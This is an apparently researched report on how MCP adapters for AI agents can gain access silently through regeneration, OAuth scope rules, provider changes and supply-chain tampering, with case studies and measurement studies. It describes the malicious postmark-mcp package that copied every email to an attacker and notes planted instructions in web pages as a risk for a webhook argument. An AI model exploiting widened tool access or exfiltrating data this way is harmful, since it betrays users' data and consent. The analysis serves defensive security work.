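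A denylist blocks only the operations its author anticipated. FastMCP's rules work like a denylist unless the developer adds a final rule that excludes everything else, because an endpoint that matches no custom rule becomes a tool by default. Developers can also write a function that sets the final result for each endpoint. This function runs on excluded endpoints too, so a mistake in it can re-include them.

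A filter that admits only GET requests stops the refund but not the other two. The HTTP standard defines GET as a safe method, which means the caller isn't asking the service to change anything. The service can still send an email, charge for the request or mark a message as read, and neither the specification format nor the generator prevents this. Read access can also do harm, since an agent that has the customer list and any means of sending text out can leak the list. The filter also blocks some harmless operations, because many APIs use POST for searches whose terms don't fit in a URL. Developers then add exceptions, and an exception written as a pattern can admit endpoints added later.

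An allowlist of exact operations is the only filter in the table that stops all three. It works best if it records each operation's method and path as well as its name. LiteLLM takes a tool's name from the operation's identifier in the specification, so if a provider moves an identifier to a different endpoint, an allowlist of names alone could let that endpoint through. Redpanda's generator keeps only one of two operations whose names collide, so if a new operation displaces an old one, the same name now calls the new operation.

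Even this kind of allowlist only controls which endpoints become tools. Because `create_invoice` is on the list, the allowlist also lets through its new `callback_url` argument and its changed default. It also doesn't stop version 2 of the service from sending emails on every `get_invoice` call.

Filtering tools does little when a few general tools cover the whole API. Cloudflare's *Build a search and execute MCP server* explains how to build an adapter with two tools. One runs model-written code that searches the specification, and the other runs model-written code that calls the API. The adapter downloads the specification at runtime, so the provider can add endpoints without changing the tools or schemas that the client receives. In the sample code, the function that sends each request checks only that the path begins with a slash, so the model's code can try endpoints that the specification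 doesn't list. Cloudflare tells developers to put authorization checks, and any approval for individual operations, in that function. An allowlist of methods and paths would have to go there as well.

As of mid-2025, Stainless's *Generate an MCP Server* described a similar arrangement with three tools, one of which could call any endpoint. Stainless, which generates client libraries for APIs, turned it on automatically for APIs with more than 50 endpoints, so adding one endpoint to an API with 50 could replace its specific tools with these general ones. The design was again meant to avoid overwhelming the model with a long list of tools.

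### Handwritten safeguards and partial regeneration

Developers often edit generated adapters, and a full regeneration can overwrite those edits. Suppose someone adds a check to `create_invoice` that rejects any amount above 1,000. After the next full regeneration, the tool has the same name and schema but no limit. This can happen even if the API hasn't changed, for instance when a developer reruns the generator to fix an unrelated fault.

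Pujara, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *DeltaMCP*, warn that full regeneration discards custom safeguards, along with logging and other additions. Their system updates only the tools that an API change affects:

1. The developer supplies the adapter's code and the old and new specifications.
2. oasdiff, a program that compares OpenAPI specifications, lists the differences. For the Azure cloud services in the study, a single list could exceed 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.
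3. DeltaMCP splits the list by endpoint and pairs each change with the code of the existing tool.
4. A language model fine-tuned for the task rewrites that tool, and ordinary code inserts the result into the adapter.

Pujara and colleagues trained three small models on more than 2,000 changes to Azure's storage API and tested DeltaMCP on five version changes in a different Azure API. DeltaMCP altered far fewer tools per update than AutoMCP, which regenerates everything, and its quality scores were more consistent. AutoMCP's score dropped on updates that touched many tools, because some schemas no longer matched and some parameters went missing. The figures for computing resources are harder to trust, because the paper's introduction reports memory use of around 12% for DeltaMCP and 30% for AutoMCP, while the results section gives nearly the same numbers in megabytes.

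The quality score combines correct syntax, successful runs by a simulated agent and agreement with the new specification, but it doesn't measure permissions. A working tool for the new refund endpoint would get the maximum score, and so could a version of `create_invoice` that had lost its spending limit.

The experiment also did not test whether safeguards survive, since AutoMCP had generated the test adapters and they presumably contained none. DeltaMCP leaves unaffected tools unchanged, so any checks in them remain. In an affected tool, a check survives only if the model copies it into the new code. For example, if the provider adds `callback_url` to `create_invoice`, the model rewrites the function that contains the spending limit.

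Public adapters may have few such safeguards to lose. Mastouri and colleagues found that only seven of 87 fully REST-backed adapters did more than routine API access, and three of those seven added controls such as rate limits or protection against prompt injection. Pujara and colleagues describe custom code as normal inside large companies, whose adapters are mostly private. Developers can also keep their changes out of the generated files. With FastMCP, for example, the endpoint rules are part of the developer's own program, which applies them again each time it builds the tools.

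### Adapters that language models write or repair

A language model may write two different adapters from the same specification. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) notes that a model's output can vary even under settings meant to prevent this, because of numerical effects and the way servers group requests into batches. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a study of C++ code, reports that one prompt can yield programs with different structures. The study used three solutions per task from each model to measure how stable the results were.

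This makes it harder to decide what an approval should refer to. An approval tied to a hash of the adapter's code may expire at every regeneration, even when the API hasn't changed. Tying it to the tool definitions instead can miss differences in the code behind them. For example, one version might let the service choose the value when `send_now` is missing, while the next sets it to `true`. Generating the code once, reviewing it and keeping it until there is a reason to change it avoids needless variation.

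Tests catch some errors in model-written updates, but how many they catch depends heavily on the inputs. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied repairs to programs after documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database SQLite. A repair counted as correct only if its output met the original requirements and it left the same files as the old program, so the standard included one kind of side effect. The main experiment used every repair that could be assembled from a fixed set of code fragments. A release check with typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, chosen using the release note, reduced this to 6.5%.

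In a further experiment, models wrote whole programs. Among the wrong programs that ran without an error, the extra input cut the share that passed from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, made few mistakes, but they were harder to catch, and the share that passed fell only from 71% to 48%.

These experiments concern correctness, not permissions, and the programs were not agent adapters. The method still applies to the invoicing example, but only if the release note mentions that `send_now` now defaults to true. A tester can then call `create_invoice` without that argument and check that the invoice remains a draft. A test suite that sets `send_now` explicitly in every call would miss the change.

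An agent that writes its own tools can be a poor judge of them. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) tested, on inputs the agent had not encountered, 84 tools that a small model had written during its work. Only seven gave any correct answers. One of the others had passed half of its checks during the session and been reused successfully, but it failed on all 12 new inputs, returning wrong values without an error on six of them. Stronger models would probably do better, but the result is a reason to test a regenerated adapter with inputs that its author, human or model, did not choose.

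## Case reports: access and side effects that grew behind an unchanged interface

An agent's OAuth access can widen when a new adapter version requests more scopes, which often brings up a consent page. The provider can also expand what an existing scope or API key allows, in which case the adapter, its tools and its credential look the same as before.

### When a request for more scopes reaches the user

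When version 2 of the invented invoicing adapter requests `invoices.write`, the user may see a consent page. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* explains that users can grant fewer scopes than an application requests and can remove some later. An application that needs more scopes can ask users for them again.

An adapter doesn't need new consent for an operation its token already covers. Of the scopes GitHub lists, only `repo` lets an OAuth app read code in private repositories, but it also lets the app change code, invite collaborators and manage webhooks, which make GitHub send event data to a chosen web address. An adapter that only reads private code therefore holds a token that can create webhooks, and if its next version adds a webhook tool, the user sees no new consent page.

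WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), an article from a company that sells sign-in software, gives a more drastic example. An agent calls `delete_production_database` using a token with the `admin:write` scope, which the user granted three hours earlier when connecting the server. The scope is sufficient, so the call goes ahead unless the client asks the user first. MCP gives the server no standard way to require proof that the user is still present.

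Some adapters run under a service account, which is an identity for a program, with permissions that an administrator sets. Microsoft's *MCP02*, a security guide, warns that MCP servers often serve many users at once, so excess permissions on one account can cause widespread damage. If an administrator widens the account's role for one team's new adapter, other teams' agents that share the account may also gain access, without their users seeing any change. Microsoft recommends role assignments that expire, so that someone has to review them.

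A company can also grant access on behalf of its employees. Descope's *MCP server security best practices* describes an optional MCP extension for this. The adapter's side accepts grants from the identity provider, the system employees use to sign in. The administrator's policy then presumably replaces each employee's consent. Descope recommends checking scopes for every tool even after such a grant.

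Access can also grow when the user's role changes. GitHub's official adapter uses a personal access token, which gives its holder the user's access within the limits of the token's scopes. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that a token with the `admin:org` scope gives no administrative access to an organization if the user isn't an owner of that organization. By the same logic, the unused scope would take effect as soon as the user became an owner.

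### MCP's rules for requesting more scopes

Model Context Protocol's list of changes for November 2025 includes incremental scope consent, which lets a client start with few permissions and request others when a call needs them. Under the Model Context Protocol rules of that release, an exchange with the invoicing adapter could run like this:

1. The client connects without a token. The server refuses with an error that should name the scopes the client needs, such as `invoices.read`.
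2. If the error names no scopes, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, `scopes_supported`.
3. The user consents, and the agent reads some invoices. It then calls `create_invoice`, and the server answers with the error `insufficient_scope` and names `invoices.create`.
4. The client sends the user back to the authorization server to approve the larger request, and then repeats the call.

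The fallback in step 2 can undermine the aim of requesting few scopes at first. The published list should contain only the scopes for basic functions, but a poorly designed generator could fill it with every scope in the API specification, and a client connecting for the first time would then request them all. In step 3, the November rules also allowed a server to add related scopes that "commonly work together", so a user who wanted to create one invoice might see a request that also covered refunds.

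The November rules left open whether a client should add the new scopes to the old ones or replace them. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, by the API software company WunderGraph, reports an infinite loop that resulted. WunderGraph's server followed MCP's security advice and named only the scopes that each operation needed. If the client replaces its scopes, a task that alternates between reading and creating invoices can never finish. The client gives up `invoices.read` to get `invoices.create`, fails at the next read, and swaps them back.

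The July 2026 Model Context Protocol rules specify that a client requesting new scopes must also include every scope it has requested so far. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that agents' tasks can run for a long time across several systems and need more privileges along the way. The protocol's list of July changes omits this rule, so a developer who reads only that list could miss it.

This procedure adds scopes and never removes any. If version 3 of the invoicing adapter drops its refund tool, the client will still request `invoices.write` the next time it needs another scope. The client's earlier requests may also include scopes the user declined, so a user who declined `invoices.write` could find it in the next request and would have to notice it and decline again.

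Some clients may not support step-up consent, in which a user approves an additional scope during a session. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (February 2026), a user of the code editor Cursor reported that the program offered no way to do this. The user had to log out completely and go through consent again. People who expect that interruption have a reason to grant every scope at the start, and later versions of the adapter then need no further approval.

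All these rules concern the client's token for the adapter. If the adapter's separate token for the upstream API gains a scope, the change may never be visible to the client.

### Google's Maps keys and the Gemini API

Google Cloud customers divide their work into projects, each with its own keys and enabled APIs. A key is a string beginning with `AIza` that a program attaches to its requests. For more than ten years, Google told developers that these keys were not secrets. It instructed developers using Google Maps to paste the key into a web page, where any visitor can read it. Google used the key only to identify which project to bill.

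*Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (Leon, Truffle Security, February 2026) showed that many of these public keys also worked for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. For example, a developer might have published a Maps key three years before a colleague enabled the Gemini API in the same project for an internal prototype. The old key then worked for Gemini too. Google showed no warning and sent no email. New keys were "unrestricted" by default, so they worked for every API enabled in the project. Keys restricted to Maps did not gain access to Gemini.

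Google's customer enabled a new API, and Google had decided that existing keys would give access to it. Anyone who copied the key from the web page could then read files that the project's owner had uploaded to Gemini, use up the project's quota or run up its bill.

Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 keys that gave access to Gemini. Willison (2026), summarizing the findings, notes that Truffle Security tested the keys by requesting Gemini's list of models, which confirmed that they worked without opening anyone's files. The keys' owners included banks, security companies, recruitment firms and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

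The count is a minimum for the pages in that archive, and it can't be turned into a rate because Leon doesn't say how many Google keys the search found in total. Leon also doesn't explain how Truffle Security separated old Maps keys from keys that were created for Gemini and then leaked. The Google key from 2023 is the clearest proof that access grew after publication. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* reports that the security firm Quokka found over 35,000 different Google keys in a scan of 250,000 mobile apps, though this counts all Google keys, whether or not they work for Gemini.

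Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. After Truffle Security sent examples from Google's own websites, Google classified the report as a bug on 2 December. By 12 December it had begun to block the exposed keys from Gemini. In January it rated the problem a privilege escalation, and it was still working on the underlying cause when the 90-day disclosure period ended on 19 February.

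It is less clear how much damage the keys did. When The Hacker News (2026) covered the findings, nobody knew whether attackers had used the weakness. The article mentions a Reddit user who blamed a stolen key for charges of $82,314 in two days, on an account that normally cost $180 a month. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) adds a small business with a $10,000 bill and a developer who spoke of a million dollars. These are the victims' own reports, and the charges may have come from stolen keys that their owners had created for Gemini and never published.

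Google has since separated the two uses. On 7 May 2026, Gemini began blocking unrestricted keys that had long been idle, and according to Google, it stopped accepting all unrestricted keys on 19 June. New keys from AI Studio, Google's website for Gemini developers, are of a new type that belongs to a service account and by default works only for Gemini. Google's documentation gives September 2026 as the date when Gemini will start rejecting all keys of the old type, including restricted ones, but doesn't confirm that this has happened.

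This case did not involve an agent adapter, but one could have had the same problem. Suppose an adapter that looked up addresses held an unrestricted Maps key. Its code would have sent requests only to Maps, so enabling Gemini would not have given the agent any new access at first. If a developer had then regenerated the adapter from the specifications of several Google services, a new tool for reading Gemini files would have worked immediately with the old key.

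### GitHub's workflow files

GitHub Actions runs automated workflows, such as testing or publishing a program, from instructions in files stored in the repository with the code. When GitHub introduced it, tokens that could write files and had previously only been able to change the repository's contents could also make GitHub run commands by writing certain files. Those commands can use a separate token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`. GitHub notes that its scopes may differ from those of the token that wrote the file, so permission to write a file can lead to other permissions.

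GitHub now requires a separate scope, `workflow`, before an OAuth token can add or change workflow files. It was already stopping some applications from writing these files by January 2019, which suggests that it had not simply overlooked the danger at first. Lightrun's *Main.workflow causes an error when publishing a new branch* reproduces a report from that month by a user of GitHub's desktop program, whose upload GitHub had rejected with the message "refusing to allow an integration to create main.workflow".

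Tokens that users created for themselves apparently worked. In *Can I edit the main.workflow github-actions file locally?*, baruchiro described a similar error, and one reply recommended a personal access token instead of the tokens issued to third-party applications. A commenter on the desktop report wrote in October 2019 that an access token worked. Neither commenter specified the token's scopes, so their comments don't prove that ordinary write permission was enough.

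GitHub Apps, a newer kind of integration with finer permissions, had the opposite problem. *Unable to create/update workflow files using the API* is a developer's report that an app could not write workflow files at all. GitHub then added a permission for this in April 2020 (GitHub, 2020).

The route through releases stayed open for longer. A GitHub release marks a particular commit, which is a saved state of the repository. In November 2023, GitHub (2023) began to require the workflow permission for creating a release if its commit changes a workflow file and no branch or tag points to that commit yet. GitHub Apps had received their workflow permission more than three years earlier. When a provider gives an old kind of data a new effect, it has to find every operation that can produce that effect, including those with unrelated names.

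The separate scope does limit automated tools in practice. *GitHub OAuth scope issue preventing writes to workflow files in Zapier integration*, a post on the forum of a company that connects web services, describes an action that could create or update files anywhere in the repository except the workflows folder, because the token lacked the `workflow` scope. The action takes a path as input, and the value of that path determines which permission the call needs. GitHub returned a "404 Not Found" error that didn't mention a scope, so the user had to work out the cause by trying different folders.

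Requiring a new scope for a side effect such as writing workflow files could break integrations that had been doing so legitimately, so a provider that prioritizes compatibility has a reason not to require one.

### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, someone deliberately added a hidden side effect to `postmark-mcp`, an adapter for the business email service Postmark. The adapter was on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Postmark had no involvement with the package and had not permitted it to use the Postmark name. According to Postmark, the publisher released 15 versions to build trust and then, in version 1.0.16, began sending a blind copy of every email to an outside address.

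Koi, the security company that discovered this, found that the publisher had copied the code of Postmark's real adapter and added one line. An agent that sent a password reset or an invoice still got a message that the email had been sent, and the intended recipient saw nothing unusual. The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them, but copies already installed kept working.

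Koi writes that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, but this package turned malicious much sooner. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and version 1.0.16 to 17 September. If those dates are right, the publisher released 15 harmless versions in about two days. A long version history is therefore weak evidence that an adapter can be trusted. Snyk issued a public warning, *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), on 26 September.

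Koi admits that its estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is a guess. It starts from 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that a fifth of them are in active use by 300 organizations, with 10 to 50 emails a day from each. Paubox puts the total at 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. The number of victims could be far smaller, because one person can download a package several times and automated programs download packages too.

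The added line needed no new permission, because the adapter's credential already allowed it to send email and Postmark supports blind copies. The publisher changed nothing else, so a client that showed the user the recipient, subject and text before each call would have shown the same details for both versions.

A firewall that allowed the adapter to contact only Postmark might not have helped either, because Postmark itself would deliver the copy to the attacker. A capability manifest would have needed to list the email recipients as well as the servers the adapter contacts.

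### Which comparison would have shown each change

The table includes the invented invoicing adapter with the three real cases because it is the only case of the four in which a new version requests more scopes. "Code" means the code of the adapter or of whatever program uses the credential.

| Change | Who made it | Comparing specifications | Comparing scopes | Comparing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
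| Invoicing adapter requests `invoices.write` | the adapter's developer | yes, if the specification lists scopes | yes | yes, if the code lists scopes |
| Maps keys open Gemini | Google, and a customer who enables the API | no, Maps stays the same | no, the key was already unrestricted | no |
| Writing a file can start a workflow | GitHub | probably not, since the call still takes a path and contents | no, until the `workflow` scope appears | no |
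| `postmark-mcp` copies emails | the package's publisher | no, Postmark's API stays the same | no | yes, one line |

For the Google keys, it would have helped to compare two lists of the APIs enabled in the project, along with each key's restrictions. For GitHub, a developer would have had to read the announcement of Actions and realize what it meant for tokens that write files, or write a workflow file with an ordinary token and check whether anything ran. For `postmark-mcp`, a tester could have sent one email and examined the request that the adapter passed to Postmark.

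Staying on an old adapter version protects users from a later malicious release, but not from a change in the provider's service. Anyone who had stayed on version 1.0.15 of `postmark-mcp` would have kept their emails private. Reviewing code before an update would have caught the email theft but neither of the other two changes.

### How often this happens, and whether regeneration has caused it

These cases show that access can grow behind an unchanged interface, but not how often it does. They became public because someone was looking for a problem or because something stopped working. Truffle Security scanned for leaked keys, Koi's software monitored new package releases, and GitHub's users complained about rejected uploads. When a change gives an agent more access and breaks nothing, no one complains. Truffle Security and Koi sell products that detect such problems. Google and Postmark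 confirmed the central facts, but Koi's commercial interest is a reason for caution about its damage estimate.

None of the three real cases involves regeneration. Google and GitHub changed services behind existing software, and the publisher of `postmark-mcp` altered copied code. No public report appears to describe an adapter that gained access because someone regenerated it from a changed API specification.

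Such cases may be rare, since few public adapters come from OpenAPI specifications. They would also be hard to recognize, because an investigator would need both versions of the specification and of the adapter, as well as a record of what the user had approved. Companies that generate adapters for their own use have little reason to publish any of these.

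## Measurements of how often tools and servers change

Researchers have compared old and new versions of thousands of API specifications and adapters, but most measured change in general rather than permission widening.

### How web APIs grow

Di Lauro, Serbout and Pautasso (2022), in *A Large-scale Empirical Assessment of Web API Size Evolution*, counted the operations in 28,712 APIs whose OpenAPI specifications came from public GitHub repositories and had more than two commits. Between the first commit and the last, 37.6% of the APIs gained operations, 5% lost some, and 57.3% ended with the same number. These are net figures, so an API that dropped one operation and added another counts as unchanged.

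In *To deprecate or to simply drop operations?*, Di Lauro, Serbout and Pautasso (2022) tracked each operation separately in 41,627 APIs. Developers added operations without removing any in 9,779 APIs, removed operations without adding any in 603, and did both in 9,122. At least 45% of the APIs therefore gained an operation.

About 11% of the removed operations later came back. If one regeneration drops `refund_invoice` from an adapter and a later one restores it, a client that stores approvals by tool name may apply the old approval to the restored tool, even if refunds now work differently.

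Serbout and Pautasso (2024), in *How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?*, compared consecutive versions of 3,075 APIs to see what kinds of changes occurred. They used oasdiff, the program DeltaMCP also uses, and found 506,273 changes. The changes below matter most for a generated adapter. A path is a web address within the API and can have several operations.

| Change in the specification | Occurrences | APIs affected |
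|---|---|---|
| New path | 37,928 | 2,182 |
| Path removed without a deprecation notice | 15,877 | 1,211 |
| New optional property in a request body | 19,814 | 1,019 |
| New permitted value for a request property | 15,853 | 324 |
| New optional request parameter | 12,794 | 1,343 |

By these counts, 71% of the APIs gained a path, although the paper's text gives the share as 48%. Some of the new paths are probably old functions at new addresses, since a moved endpoint would count as one removal and one addition. But a generator that makes one tool per operation would still turn most of these additions into new tools, and the new optional properties and parameters into new arguments. Every kind of change in the table except removal leaves old calls working.

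All 3,075 APIs use semantic versioning, in which a version such as 2.3.1 has a major, a minor and a patch number. Developers should raise the major number for incompatible changes, the minor number for compatible new features and the patch number for bug fixes. Of the 2,881 version changes that added a path, 405 changed the major number, 1,201 the minor number and 985 only the patch number. The rest changed only a label such as "beta". A company that reviews its adapters only after major API releases would miss most of these changes, and one that also reviews them after minor releases would still miss about 44%. Stricter version numbering would help only with the patch releases, because a new endpoint belongs in a minor release under the rules.

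Researchers in the same group have published different results on how often changes break existing programs. Serbout (2025), in *Web API Design and Evolution*, reports that breaking changes are 2.44 times as common as non-breaking ones. The 2024 paper counted more non-breaking changes (181,916) than breaking ones (151,329), plus 173,028 that could be either, depending on how tolerant the programs are. The difference matters little for permissions, because both kinds of change can widen them.

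None of these percentages describes a typical commercial API. Public repositories contain prototypes, teaching examples and copies, and the 2024 paper selected APIs with at least ten commits, which favours active projects.

### Security declarations that don't keep up

A provider can add an endpoint without documenting what credentials it requires. *Mining Security Documentation Practices in OpenAPI Descriptions* (Muñoz Hurtado, Serbout and Pautasso, 2025) covers the specifications of 270,564 APIs from 2015 to 2023. For 61.6% of the APIs, no version of the specification defined an authentication method. Another 6,242 APIs defined one in some versions but not in others. The services may still have required credentials, since a developer can protect an API and leave this out of its specification.

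Muñoz Hurtado and her co-authors also compared the first and last versions of 2,442 APIs with more than ten commits. In 939 of these, the number of operations changed but the number with a declared security requirement did not, presumably in many cases because it was zero throughout. The two numbers changed by the same amount in only 550 APIs. In 431 others, the number of secured operations changed but fell behind the total.

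For many APIs, then, comparing specifications would show a new refund endpoint but not which scope it needs. The study also counts only whether an operation has a security requirement, so the count would stay the same if a provider replaced `invoices.create` with the broader `invoices.write`.

### Changes in the MCP registry

The official MCP registry is a public catalogue of servers. Each record contains a short description and usually the name of a software package, the web address of a hosted server, or both. The records contain no tool definitions, so a study of the registry can show that a publisher changed a listing but not that an agent gained a tool or an argument.

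For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole registry in August 2026. It held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. Kraishan compared the descriptions, package names and web addresses in consecutive records for the 8,900 servers with more than one version. At least one of these fields had changed for 51.1% of those servers.

Kraishan also reports that 40.6% changed silently, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. This definition covers more than silent permission widening, because it counts every rewritten description, even a corrected spelling mistake. Descriptions were rewritten on 3,242 servers, which accounts for most of the figure.

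The most worrying group is the 370 servers (4.2% of those with several versions) that kept their registry name but moved to a different host. A client that follows the new record sends its requests, and perhaps a credential, to another machine. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of these moves were malicious and expects most were routine migrations. But neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover from the record alone.

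Servers with a silent change had about three times the odds of a high-severity warning from Kraishan's code scanner, mostly for accepting network connections without authentication. Kraishan suggests that immature development practices lead to both frequent changes and weak security. Code size could also explain the link, since this comparison does not adjust for it and servers with more code files had much higher odds of a warning in Kraishan's separate statistical model.

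*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, using 120 saved copies. Bharti hashed each server's complete record and, separately, its description. Of the 18,748 servers that appeared in enough copies to compare, 75.2% never changed.

This doesn't conflict with Kraishan's 51.1%, because Kraishan left out servers that had published only one version and so had no earlier record to compare. If those servers count as unchanged, the two results are close.

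| | Kraishan | Bharti |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2025 to August 2026 | 30 April to 28 July 2026 |
| Servers that changed | 4,547 | 4,652 |
| Share of the servers each study used | 51.1% of 8,900 | 24.8% of 18,748 |
| Share with single-version servers included | 21.0% of 21,643 | 24.8% of 18,748 |

Bharti found slightly more change in a much shorter period, probably because the hash covers the whole record. A new version number alone would change the hash, whereas Kraishan's list of changes has no category for new version numbers.

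The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes Bharti recorded. The average daily rate of change is therefore a poor guide to how long an approval stays current. Compounding that rate predicts that 35.8% of servers will change within 30 days, but only 11.9% did, because the same servers kept changing. Only 3.3% changed their description in that time.

New servers change more often than old ones. Bharti followed a group of 5,594 servers from their first appearance, and they averaged 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week and 6.9 by the tenth. Someone who approves a server in its first week is therefore more likely to see it change soon afterward than someone who approves it later.

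Some publishers state the number of tools in their servers' descriptions, which indirectly shows how tool lists grow. Among 861 such servers, Bharti counted 17 decreases and 248 increases, including one from 8 tools to 27 in a single day. But publishers write these numbers themselves, and they have more reason to advertise new tools than to report removals.

### What version numbers leave out

A registry record must have a version number, which the publisher can't change once it is published. Lane (2026), in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You*, counted 66,954 records for 20,359 servers and found that 96.9% of the version numbers follow the recommended semantic versioning format. 59.5% of the servers had only one published version, which matches Kraishan's data, and only about 1.5% had ever been given the registry's deprecation status.

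A version number applies to the whole server. Lane found no rule or convention for versioning the tools inside it, so a user who sees 1.4.0 become 1.5.0 can't tell whether the agent gained a tool. The registry also has no field for announcing that a single tool will be removed. Among 369 repositories where companies publish servers for their own services, only one introductory file mentioned a planned end date.

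Lane is more concerned about tool descriptions. Of the 61,097 tools in his catalogue, 58,937 have prose descriptions. A developer who rewrites "creates a draft invoice" as "creates an invoice and is the preferred way to bill a customer" may change how often the agent uses the tool, even though the schema and the upstream API stay the same. The change gives the agent no new authority, but it can lead the agent to use authority the user expected to matter only rarely.

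### Tool lists from old releases

Researchers can get around the registry's limits by installing old releases and listing their tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 515 npm servers, covering 9,273 versions and 6,436 different tools. The average numbers of tools and parameters both rose from early versions to late ones. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of a server's original tools and dropped another 22.1%.

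The most common kind of change was a new tool description, followed by a new tool. New optional parameters ranked fourth on their own and sixth when combined with a rewritten description. Like the API studies, these results show that adapters grow mainly by compatible additions. But Liu and colleagues did not examine what the new tools and parameters let an agent do, so a new search filter and a new payment address would count as the same kind of change.

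The researchers also arranged each server's versions by their position in its history, so version 8 of 10 counts as 80% of the way through. This shows the direction of change but not how many changes a user would see in a month. The sample may be unusual, because they started with 1,461 packages and kept only those they could still run.

Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 hosted servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%, which they attribute mainly to compatibility problems as the servers changed. Frequent failures give developers a reason to regenerate adapters quickly and users a reason to accept the new version without much scrutiny.

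### A direct count of widened tool schemas

Ameur and colleagues checked whether changes to real tools widened what an agent could send. Their pilot study covered the official reference servers and the 15 most downloaded third-party servers on npm that run locally and list their tools when given dummy credentials. They sampled up to 20 releases per package from January 2025 to September 2026 and installed each release with the supporting packages available on its publication date. Of the 657 releases sampled, 604 returned a tool list, and these came from 39 packages.

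The researchers compared each release with the next one in the sample, which gave 565 pairs. They counted a change whenever a tool appeared in both releases with different input schemas, and found 1,197 changes. In 580 of these, every call that was valid before remained valid. Of these 580 compatible changes, 412 allowed new values for at least one declared argument or for undeclared fields. The counts exclude the 907 tools that appeared for the first time, even though a new tool is the most obvious way for an agent to gain authority.

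The 412 widenings took several forms, and one change could involve more than one of them.

| How the schema widened | Changes |
|---|---|
| New argument where the old schema rejected undeclared fields | 167 |
| Existing argument accepts more values | 134 |
| An object starts to accept undeclared fields | 129 |
| Required argument becomes optional | 45 |
| Declared argument disappears from an object that accepts undeclared fields | 33 |
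| Argument newly accepts `null` | 21 |
| New nested object accepts undeclared fields | 17 |
| Declared default changes | 1 |

Only one compatible change altered a declared default, so changes like the one to `send_now` in the invented invoicing adapter seem rare in tool schemas. The study can't rule out changes to defaults that exist only in the adapter's code or the upstream service. The 129 objects that began to accept undeclared fields are easier to overlook, because nothing new appears in the list of arguments.

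Many of the 412 changes were probably harmless, such as a new limit on search results. To find the serious ones, Ameur and colleagues used a program that flags authority-bearing arguments by patterns in their names, and it flagged 84 of the compatible changes. They then tested the program against human judgement.

1. Two of the authors separately labelled 176 arguments. The program had flagged 44 of these and passed over the other 132, all of them newly added. The annotators did not see its answers and had no suggestions from an AI system.
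2. They agreed on 84% of the arguments. Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance, was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most of the disagreement came from one annotator, who answered "unsure" 25 times.
3. A third author decided the 29 cases on which the two disagreed.

The final labels confirmed 66 of the 84 flagged changes and added 10 that the program had missed, for a total of at least 76. The total could be higher because the researchers looked for missed cases only among newly added arguments, not among existing arguments that had begun to accept more values. The program had missed `saveScript` and `webhook.headers`, for example, which shows that names are an unreliable guide to authority. All three judges were study authors, and they had discarded an earlier round of labels because it relied too heavily on the schema's structure to interpret authority. Other people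 might label some of the changes differently.

A release of the adapter for Firecrawl, a service that extracts text from websites, added a `webhookUrl` argument. It lets the agent choose where the service sends data, as `callback_url` does in the invented invoicing adapter. Planted instructions are a particular danger because the agent's job is to read web pages. In the adapter for GitLab, a code host, a new `target_project_id` argument lets the agent choose which project an action applies to. A user who had approved the tool for work on one project might not expect it to reach another.

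### How far the pilot's numbers generalise

The 84 flagged changes came from six servers, two of which account for 62 of the changes. One, which automates mobile phones, added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools, and the other, for an error-tracking service, added a region address to 15. Counting each tool separately makes such decisions look more common than they are, since one developer can quickly add the same argument to dozens of tools. Counted by release, flagged changes occurred in 20 of the 228 third-party pairs, or about 9%.

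Ameur and colleagues repeatedly resampled their packages to test how much their result depends on which packages they chose. Flagged changes make up 14.5% of compatible changes in the full data, but between 3.5% and 25.2% in most of the samples. They present the study as proof that such widenings exist, not as an estimate of how common they are.

The program flagged no compatible changes in the official servers. This is weak evidence that their developers are more careful, because official servers had only 63 compatible schema changes, compared with 517 in the third-party group. At the third-party rate, the program would have flagged about ten, but such changes come in clusters, so a group this small could easily have none by chance. Of the 63 changes, 34 did widen some argument or open an object to undeclared fields. The paper doesn't say whether any of the ten cases the program missed came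 from official servers.

The sample also leaves out hosted servers and any server that requires a real credential to list its tools. These servers may have the most valuable access. But the study may overstate how often an average adapter changes, because popular packages tend to have active developers.

### Scopes, side effects and regenerated adapters

No study appears to have measured how often an update gives an adapter broader OAuth scopes. Ameur and colleagues ran their servers with dummy credentials, so they could not observe what a real token would permit. Kraishan's scanner searched source code for excessive permissions, but only in one snapshot. Kraishan checked 42 of these excessive-permission warnings by hand and found that 10 were correct. To measure scope changes, a researcher would need the permissions each release requests and the provider's description of what they allowed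 at the time.

Side effects are harder still to count. Someone would have to call the same tool before and after an update and check what happened in the upstream service, such as whether reading an invoice now sends an email. None of the studies did this on real releases. A test account would make this possible for some services, but providers seldom keep old versions available for comparison.

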